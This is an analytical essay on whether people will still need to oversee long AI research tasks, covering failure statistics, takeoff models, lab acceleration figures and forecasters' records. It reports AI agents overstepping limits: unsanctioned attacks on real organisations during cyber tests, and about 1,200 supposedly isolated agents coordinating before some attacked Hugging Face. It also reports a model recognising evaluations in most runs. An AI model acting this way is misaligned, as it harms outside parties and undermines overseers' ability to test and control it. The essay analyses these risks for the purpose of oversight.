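Littlewood and Strigini worked out the consequences for very high reliability in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Their examples included the software that keeps an airliner in the air, which is usually required to have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. They also showed that if all we know about a system is that it has run for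 a given time without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about even. Testing alone could not support the strictest claims, and they doubted that the other evidence available to engineers would be enough to support them.

Most errors in AI research, such as one that wastes a month, do not need to be prevented as reliably as an airliner crash. But losing control of AI development would be far worse than losing an aircraft, and a company could not run enough trials to show that its agents would never cause such a loss of control.

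The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes 122 runs of the institute's own cyber tests, in 10 of which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. If the runs are treated as independent trials of a single system, these figures suggest a true rate between 4 and 15 percent. However, the runs involved several models, and the conditions were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Agents with tighter restrictions would presumably do this less often.

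Any failure count depends on how failures are detected. The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems, and only the investigation that followed found the ten runs. Someone who checked only whether the agents solved the challenge could have recorded all 122 runs as incident-free.

### Why rapid growth weakens a clean record

The 3/n bound applies only to the system tested. Suppose a company completes and checks 25 month-long projects each month and replaces its model every three months. Each model then builds up a record of only 75 projects, which leaves a failure rate of up to 4 percent plausible. Earlier models' records still have some value, since successive models share much of their training. If each project by an older model counts for a tenth of one by the current model, a year's 300 projects lower the bound to about 3 percent. But nobody has a good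 way to choose that fraction, and a large jump in capability could make it close to zero.

Such jumps do happen. The institute spent five months designing Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest hacking test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report. Sol's record of failure would not have protected a network owner who relied on it. Real networks may be harder to break into, because the simulation had no human defenders and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards. More generally, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete had been doubling every eight months, and by February the doubling time had fallen below five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human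 control, Burnham warns*. At five months per doubling, agents would be doing tasks about five times as long by the end of a year spent collecting a safety record.

Faster agents could also collect evidence faster, since hundreds of copies can work at once and finish a month's work in days, but the time needed for human review would limit this gain. If a person needs two days to check each project for serious errors, one reviewer would need 600 working days to check 300 projects, or two and a half years at 20 working days a month. The company could hire more reviewers or use AI overseers, but with AI overseers the record would only be as good as their checking.

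Copies of one model also share its flaws, so a large number of runs may provide much less information than it appears to. Suppose a company runs 300 projects in ten batches of 30, and whatever makes one copy in a batch fail makes the other 29 fail too. The company then has ten independent trials, and the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26 percent. Failures have also spread between agents in practice. *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post by ai-monitor, reports that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days, and about 700 of them then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Testing agents individually would not have shown what the group would do, however many tests were run.

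A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. ai-monitor reports that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was under evaluation in 85 percent of the institute's test runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them. If the same share applied to 300 clean projects, only 45 of them would show how the model acts when it does not detect a test, and a failure rate of 6 or 7 percent would remain plausible. This reading is pessimistic, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it normally would. But anyone who relies on all 300 projects in a safety case has to give some reason to believe that the model did so.

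### Allowing for flawed arguments

Testers can calculate how high a failure rate could still be after a run of tests with no failures. It is harder to allow for the chance that an argument contains a mistake nobody has noticed. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that when an argument gives an extreme probability, the chance that the argument is flawed is often much larger than the risk it was supposed to measure. One of their examples is the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers may have calculated correctly from their assumptions, but they had treated a form of lithium as inert. It took part in the reaction, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8.

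The correction averages over the two possibilities. Let X be the claim and A the argument for it:

P(X) = P(X if A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X if A is flawed) × P(A is flawed)

Suppose a forecaster has an argument that gives a 99 percent probability that oversight of long research tasks will still be needed in fact in 2028. The argument might be that agents will go on making serious errors and that people will catch some of those that automated checks miss. She thinks it is sound with a probability of 85 percent. It could be flawed if, for example, people turned out to catch nothing that the automated checks had missed, or if they introduced as many errors as they removed. Setting the argument aside, she would put the claim at 60 percent on everything else she knows. Then

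0.99 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.15 ≈ 0.93

The forecaster should say 93 percent. A forecast of 99 percent is better than one of 90 only above 96 percent, so if she had to choose between those two, she should choose 90. Strengthening the argument's conclusion would hardly help, because even if the argument, when sound, made the outcome certain, her forecast would rise only to 94 percent. To reach 99 percent, she would need to be much surer that the argument is sound or find a second one with different weaknesses. If she had two such arguments, each with an 85 percent chance of being sound and with unrelated flaws, the chance that both were flawed would be only about 2 percent, and her forecast would rise to 98 percent. In practice, arguments for oversight tend to share the assumption that people are good at catching errors, so they would often fail together.

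The same correction applies to a company that wants to drop oversight. If its safety case is sound, there is a 99.9 percent chance that the agents are harmless. If the case is unsound, an auditor would put that chance at 50 percent. An auditor who thinks the case is 90 percent likely to be sound should therefore put the overall chance that the agents are harmless at about 95 percent. That leaves a risk of about one in twenty, rather than one in a thousand, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the case is wrong.

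The 85 percent also depends on an argument that may be flawed. Uncertainty about the figure need not change the forecast. For example, if the forecaster thinks 75 and 95 are equally likely to be right, the average is still 85 and the forecast is still 93. A consistent bias would be more serious, and people are likely to overrate their own arguments. The best check is probably how often similar arguments have failed before, where records exist.

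### The AI Security Institute's letter

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, discuss AI systems that help to build their successors. They write that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They limit this claim to "the current course" and open the sentence with "We believe, though remain highly uncertain".

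The wording of that sentence limits what the directors are committed to. "On the current course" makes the claim conditional, so it would not apply if governments or companies changed direction. "Could" makes it a claim about what is possible, and the directors say they are highly uncertain even about that. The sentence gives no date or probability, so no event could prove it wrong and nobody can score it. The Straits Times also quotes them as writing that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". This describes a change but not a level, so it would be true whether the chance had risen from 1 percent to 10 or from 40 to 70.

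People read such phrases very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of those responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. The prime minister would have learned more if the institute had given a number, even a rough one with a wide range.

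The letter is calibrated in a looser sense, because the directors were much firmer about the lack of evidence for present safety techniques than about the speed of future progress. Inc. Russia reports that they thought development could speed up considerably as early as 2027 but admitted they did not know when or by how much. It could be slowed by shortages of computing power and training data, or by AI systems' inability to interpret ambiguous results on their own. The directors also acknowledged that many of their figures came from the developers' own assessments.

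The main sentence of De Zoete and Burnikell's letter concerns whether people will be able to oversee AI systems, not whether the systems will need oversight. The letter is easily mistaken for a stronger claim, but they did not predict a takeoff, say that people will lose control of AI, or claim that oversight will always be necessary. If capabilities outgrew people's ability to oversee them, the need for oversight might be greater than ever, but the people assigned to it would catch fewer errors. Anyone who cites the letter as evidence that effective oversight will continue has nearly reversed its meaning.

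Some of the hedging disappeared within a day. The Associated Press reported that the institute believes its claim "though is not certain". Someone who is 95 percent sure can truthfully say that she is not certain, but not that she is highly uncertain. Burnham went further, saying the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". Readers who saw only the coverage could reasonably have concluded that the institute was more confident than it was.

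The institute's forecasting record suggests that its uncertainty is genuine, but that it has tended to underestimate progress. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," de Zoete said afterwards. One miss cannot show that a forecaster is badly calibrated. The logarithmic penalty for this one would be 1.2 if the institute had been 70 percent sure and 4.6 if it had been 99 percent sure, but Engadget gives no probability. The better evidence is that cyber capabilities in 2026 progressed faster than the institute's forecasts even though it kept revising them upwards, as CursDeGuvernare reports. A calibrated forecaster's revisions should go up about as readily as down, because if she could predict the direction of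 a revision, she should already have made it. The institute seems to have underestimated progress in hacking. It is less clear whether it also underestimates the danger to oversight, since a model can get much better at breaking into networks without becoming harder to supervise.

### Why neither side has a guarantee

Guaranteeing that oversight will stay necessary would require ruling out every system that works harmlessly without people, including ones nobody has designed yet. No known argument does that. According to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If they are right, oversight could still be needed after alignment research succeeds. But their argument is also about what could happen, and a forecaster should allow for hidden flaws in it as in any other.

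No one can currently guarantee that companies can drop oversight, either. That would require a proof about the agents, a world model accurate enough to make the proof relevant, and a new proof for each generation of agents unless the first one covered its successors. The lack of this guarantee justifies keeping people involved for now, but it doesn't make it certain that they will be needed in 2028 or later. A forecaster can be 93 percent confident that they will be and still expect to be wrong about one time in fourteen.

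## Forecasts of rapid AI progress and how earlier ones turned out

Whether people will still need to oversee long research tasks in 2028 depends partly on which AI systems exist by then. The agents of 2028 could be many generations beyond today's if AI research speeds itself up, but otherwise they may be little more than improved versions of what companies already use. Forecasters who expect such a takeoff mostly reason from one simple model of the feedback between AI and AI research. A small change to one number in that model turns the takeoff into a gradual slowdown.

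### The feedback loop

Suppose that a company has a fixed stock of chips, and let S be the level of its AI software, measured by how much work the software gets out of those chips. Two things determine how fast S grows. More research labour speeds it up, and doubling the labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each doubling of S divides the growth rate by 2^β. With k as a constant,

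growth rate of S = k × labour^λ × S^(−β)

As long as people do the research, labour grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so labour grows in step with S. Putting S in the place of labour gives

growth rate of S = k × S^(λ−β)

Whether doublings of S speed up or slow down now depends on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each doubling adds more than enough research labour to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is exactly 1, doublings come at a steady rate, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the last.

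If β is 1 and the first doubling takes four months, each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 3.5 months | 4 months | 4.6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.1 months | 4 months | 13.9 months |
| All ten doublings | 23 months | 40 months | 81 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. They take under two years in the first column and nearly seven in the last, but the second doubling differs by only about a month between the two. An outside observer would therefore struggle to tell early on which column described the company.

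If r stayed at 1.2 forever, the formula would give infinitely many doublings within 31 months. That can't happen, so r must eventually fall, and the practical question is how far software improves first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, notes that we can't tell how fast growth will be just from the existence of a feedback loop. It lists energy, data and human decisions among the possible limits. Human decisions can be a limit because a company slows the loop when it has people review every new generation of agents.

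### What the estimates of r rest on

Nobody has seen an AI laboratory run without human researchers, so estimates of r come from the past. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. If software improved at a steady rate while the effort behind it kept growing, the extra effort must have just offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case

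r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

Eth and Davidson use image recognition as one example. OpenAI found that between 2012 and 2017 the computing power the best programs needed to get the same results fell to an eighteenth, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If research effort in the field doubled every 20 months (an invented figure), r would be about 1.3. If it doubled every 12 months, r would be 0.8. Eth and Davidson looked at several areas of computing, using the number of researchers as a proxy for effort, and concluded that software had probably grown faster than effort, which would put r above 1.

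The number of researchers is a poor measure of research effort. If newcomers to a growing field contributed less than its pioneers, effort grew more slowly than headcount, and the true r is higher than the estimate. But researchers also had more and more computing power for their experiments. If that caused part of the progress, the estimate of r is too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips.

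The same problem affects forecasts, because AI researchers also need to run experiments. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers without adding chips multiplies useful research effort by only 2^0.7. An r of 1.2 then falls to 0.84, and ten doublings take 69 months instead of 23. If careful thought couldn't replace any experiments, extra researchers would add nothing because they would just be waiting for chips. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If that compute fell as fast as software improved, r would return to 1.2. This seems least likely for experiments that are useful only when run at the full size of the newest models.

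Their other main obstacle is training time. In the example with r at 1.2, the last two doublings together take about two and a half months. If training a new model takes three months, the researchers working on the tenth doubling can't yet use a model trained with the gains from the ninth. Some improvements, such as better tools around an existing model, don't need a new one, so training time would slow the loop without stopping it.

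*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) extended the analysis to a network of research fields. In a network, progress can accelerate even if r for software alone is a little below 1, for example because AI systems also design better chips. Revenue can create a similar feedback loop, since better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models that loop but leaves for future work measuring whether it is strong enough to sustain itself. It also leaves open what research yields "off the balanced growth path", meaning outside long periods of steady growth. This gap matters because historical estimates of r come from periods of steady growth, whereas a takeoff would suddenly add a large amount of labour to a nearly fixed stock of chips.

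GovAI's September paper argues more confidently that feedback could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate, though it describes the evidence as preliminary. Its authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who can see data unavailable to outsiders. From published evidence alone, it is hard to justify a probability far from 50% that r will exceed 1 when AI systems take over the research.

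### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Outsiders know most about Anthropic, where four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks this autumn, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

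The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

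The baseline is uncertain too. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look larger. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures it examined, though it could not settle on a precise growth rate. The speedup seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A company's progress can therefore speed up because of one good idea, without any feedback loop.

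METR attributes most of the present speed-up to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration in October, though other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was the biggest factor. The AI systems mostly helped people do research and seldom made important contributions on their own.

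Anthropic's own figures seemed lower. In its public risk report of August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below twofold in the private version and considered it more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded twofold. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Several other figures have been cited, but they measure different things.

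| Source | What the figure measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report | Effect of AI on the speed of research, models up to mid-July | below 2 |
| Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model | Growth of the index, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate | Growth of the index, with those models | 1.9 |
| METR's estimate with other companies' models | Growth of the index across companies | 1.4 |
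| Informal staff polls in October | Employees' own productivity with the best internal model | 12 |

Anthropic and its reviewers hardly disagree about the facts. METR considered a later date and newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Most of the remaining dispute is about how to describe a number close to two, which matters because crossing thresholds has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR had judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because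 it relied on a weak staff survey.

The figure of 12 comes from employees who voted with emoji reactions on the company's Slack, and METR gave it very little weight. Individual researchers could become much more productive while the company as a whole moves only twice as fast. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of individual Anthropic researchers. He started from the company's statement that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, a researcher who sets up ten experiments in the time one used to take may have to wait for chips to run them.

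Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact unpublished information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public with expert testimony rather than evidence. The testimony deserves weight because METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but less weight than a result others could reproduce.

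Even a confirmed doubling would be weak evidence about r, because progress can speed up while AI takes over a growing share of the research, whether r is 1.2 or 0.8. The two values can be told apart only once there is little human work left to take over. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it said it was not confident about them.

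### Fast and slow forecasts

The METR report moved some forecasts more than a year earlier within days. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that depicted a takeoff during 2027. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR is right, AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have automated researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given even odds that this would happen before 2029.

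Others read the same report more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who already expected rapid progress, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam thinks the fast forecasts start from the wrong data. He writes that agents inside OpenAI and Google handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. His objection also applies to the METR report, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to specify and score.

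The slower forecasts come from larger and more varied groups. In July 2026, the median forecast on the platform Metaculus for the date of the "first general AI system" was October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported the views of a panel of experts and of superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions.

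| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best people without AI | 2027 |
| Kwa's model | February 2026 | AI has automated 99 percent of AI research and development | about 2032 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April and May 2026 | AI outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
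| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April and May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The experts' date applies only if the milestone comes before 2100, and the panel's median chance of that was 80 percent. Together, these figures give roughly a 40 percent chance that the milestone comes by 2050. The forecasts differ less than they seem to, because the institute's milestone is much more demanding than that of Lifland and colleagues. Someone could expect automated AI research in 2030 and still think that AI will take many more years to outperform lawyers and managers at every part of their jobs. But if r is above 1, the later milestones should follow the first one quickly, so anyone who expects a wide gap between the dates is in effect predicting that there won't be a takeoff. The slower forecasts were all made before the METR report, so we can't tell how much it would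 have changed them.

Kwa's model is the most direct comparison because it is a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model and covers only AI research. METR's *Notes* describe it as having only eight parameters. Kwa's model was nine months older than the November update and used a different milestone, and these two differences could explain much of the five-year gap. The rest would come from assumptions that no data have yet settled.

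*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 in which 25 researchers explained their reasoning. About half were current or former researchers at the leading companies. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. This could be because company researchers see better data, or because people who expect a takeoff are more likely to join the companies. The interviews can't show which explanation is right, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and some were recruited because they had written about recursive self-improvement. The interviews also took place just before the period when METR found the speed-up.

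Seventeen of the 25 expected companies to keep more of their best systems for coding or research to themselves. That was a good forecast, at least for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, when unreleased models were behind its fastest measured progress.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Expert panels have tended to underestimate AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that models went on to achieve on several standard benchmarks. The superforecasters did worse than the experts because they assumed that the world would change slowly, which is usually a good assumption. In a 2026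 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its later panel is substantially underestimating progress.

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75 percent. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. They were grading their own work, and the result depends on the method: the median over individual predictions was 84 percent. Still, by almost any of these figures, the scenario was too fast. At 65 percent of its pace, the takeoff it placed in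 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The November update put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario, but it compared how much AI was speeding up research, while the grading compared how capable AI had become. Both results can be right, because models can be less capable than the scenario predicted and still help researchers more than it predicted. The predicted date for the takeoff, the most important part of the scenario, has not yet arrived.

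The group has also changed its mind often. Around the turn of the year, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", a system that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). New measurements explain part of the shift. Kokotajlo also lowered the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to handle at an 80 percent success rate, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, this change alone moves the date about six months earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which task length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any would. They added two other methods, one of which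 extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers.

The group's frequent revisions show how little one should rely on its latest forecast date, although revising often is not a fault and the group does so openly, in both directions. It published the November update within a week of the METR report and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

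Metaculus forecasts have moved even further. Benjamin Todd of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours noted in 2025 that the platform's average forecast for artificial general intelligence had fallen in four years from about 50 years away to about five. In July 2026, the median forecast was October 2032, about six years away. So the big change came during the early 2020s, and the predicted time remaining has stayed nearly level since, even though models improved enormously. Forecasters may have already expected the improvement, or they may be slow to react to it.

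People close to the research have also been surprised. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

The panels and METR's researchers underestimated progress and the scenario writers overestimated it, so a forecaster can't correct for these errors by moving every date in the same direction. She can widen her intervals instead. The *AI 2027* grading suggests that a fast forecast may need to be stretched by a third to a half, which would turn 12 months into 16 to 18. Uncertainty about r adds much more, because in the worked example it changed the time for ten doublings by a factor of three and a half. An 80 percent interval for the date when AI systems can do AI research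 without people should therefore begin in 2027 and probably not end before the late 2030s. A probability below about 20 percent or above about 70 percent that this happens by the end of 2028 would be hard to defend. Both limits are judgements, but a narrower range would require trusting one group of forecasters more than any group's record justifies.

### From speed to oversight

Inferring from rapid AI progress that people must oversee AI requires two further premises. The systems have to make serious errors or do harm deliberately, and people have to be able to catch enough of it to make a difference. A forecast of rapid progress does not by itself support either premise.

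Warnings about an AI takeoff often combine several claims in one sentence. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a world where a disaster within six months kills very large numbers of people or AI overthrows the government. The magazine calls this view an outlier even among people who worry about such risks. For the warning to come true, AI would have to become very capable very quickly, act against people's interests and get past whatever safeguards exist. The METR report is mainly relevant to the first condition. A forecaster who becomes more confident that AI will advance that quickly should not automatically raise her estimates of the other two.

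Speed does affect how much happens before anyone notices a mistake. Suppose people need six months to discover a flaw in a new training method. In the example with r at 1.2, software doubles about 1.6 times in the first six months and about 4.2 times in the last six, so the same delay would let the company build on a later flaw through more doublings. With r at 0.8, software doubles less than half a time in the last six months, and a reviewer who is slow today would find it easier to keep up.

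A similar delay has already occurred. METR's review of Anthropic's August report covered the models the company had in mid-July, but it came out on 5 November, almost 16 weeks later. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models. If the reviewers had found a serious danger in the July models, the company might already have used those models to help build their successors. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company and see its models during development, could shorten the delay, but they would not eliminate it, because some flaws show up only after long use.

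Oversight is worth its cost when p × q × L > c, and faster research can change two of these quantities in opposite directions. The loss L from an uncaught error may grow because more work builds on it, while the share of errors q that people catch in time may shrink. In the earlier invented example, reviewers who caught half the errors prevented an average loss of $50,000 at a cost of $20,000. Suppose faster research doubles the loss from an uncaught error to $10 million but cuts the share caught from half to a tenth. Oversight then prevents an average loss of only $20,000, which equals its cost, even though the expected loss without oversight has doubled to $200,000.

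The forecasts bear more directly on whether people are needed for success, but less than the name "superhuman AI researcher" suggests. The definition compares AI working alone with people working without AI, not with people and AI working together. A company could therefore reach the milestone while its researchers still improved the results, for example by choosing which problems to work on. Reaching it would make agents less likely to get stuck without people, but it would not show that people had nothing left to add, and it would not be evidence about safety.

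A forecast of how fast AI will progress should have little effect on a forecast of whether oversight will be needed, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90 percent chance that oversight will be needed if there is a takeoff, and an 85 percent chance if there isn't. Raising her probability of a takeoff from 30 to 70 percent moves her overall estimate only from 86.5 to 88.5 percent. Suppose she also thinks oversight has a 30 percent chance of being effective in a takeoff and a 60 percent chance otherwise. The same increase in her probability of a takeoff lowers her estimate that oversight will work from 51 to 39 percent. Someone who thinks a takeoff would produce much safer or much more dangerous systems would see a larger change in the first estimate.

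## Whether long research tasks still need people to succeed

Agents can't yet do a month of research on their own. OpenAI, which publishes the most detailed figures, estimates that its agents fail more than half the time even on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But success rates are rising quickly, and an agent that notices a failure can try again. Whether agents can find and fix their own mistakes will largely determine how long research projects still need people to succeed.

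### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The October agents therefore did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had done on the shorter ones, so the length of task they could finish at a given success rate at least roughly doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Some of the gain may therefore come from researchers learning what the agents do badly and no longer assigning them those tasks.

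The rates also vary greatly between kinds of work. Two of the figures below come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the rest come from OpenAI.

| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 percent |
| Answering technical questions | 72 percent |
| Launching training runs | 35 percent |
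| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29 percent |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25 percent |

A long project usually involves several kinds of work. If a project needed one task of each of the five kinds in the table, and the outcomes were independent, agents would complete all five tasks without help about once in 70 attempts.

For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify tasks done by OpenAI's own agents as successes or failures, leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Naam notes that the November report updated the method. If OpenAI still leaves out uncertain outcomes, the figures are least informative about open-ended research, where success is seldom obvious. Some recorded successes may also contain errors that nobody has found. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments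 that look complete can need substantial human correction. But Naam points out that some failures are not the agents' fault, because researchers sometimes give them ambiguous or impossible tasks.

According to the September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Some of those tasks would have succeeded anyway, so fewer needed the help. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

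People also supplied most of the ideas. Infobae reports that the researchers responsible for pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that a person came up with the main idea, but that it only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

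OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of the team's headcount. The researchers evidently value the agents very highly, but they may still depend on the colleagues they would keep.

### Anthropic's index

According to an index that Anthropic publishes, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's use of "led" closely resembles level 4 on a scale that Epoch AI's *Toward an O∗NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed in June. The scale runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task while a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises,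 corrects its course and approves the result.

Claude could therefore lead all of Anthropic's research while people still supervised every task. The index can show that people are doing less of the work, but not that the work would succeed without them. A quarter of the work also isn't equivalent to a quarter of the progress, because the tasks that agents can't yet do increasingly limit the pace.

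Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which could bias the results. The record of a session shows everything an agent did, but it may show only one line from a supervisor who spent an hour working out what was wrong. A model that rates the session from the record could easily give the agent too much credit. Anthropic could measure this bias by having people who did the work rate a sample of the same tasks.

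### Tests of open-ended research

Neither company's figures measure success on a whole research project. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with the two unpublished papers described earlier, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and they had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. They completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results.

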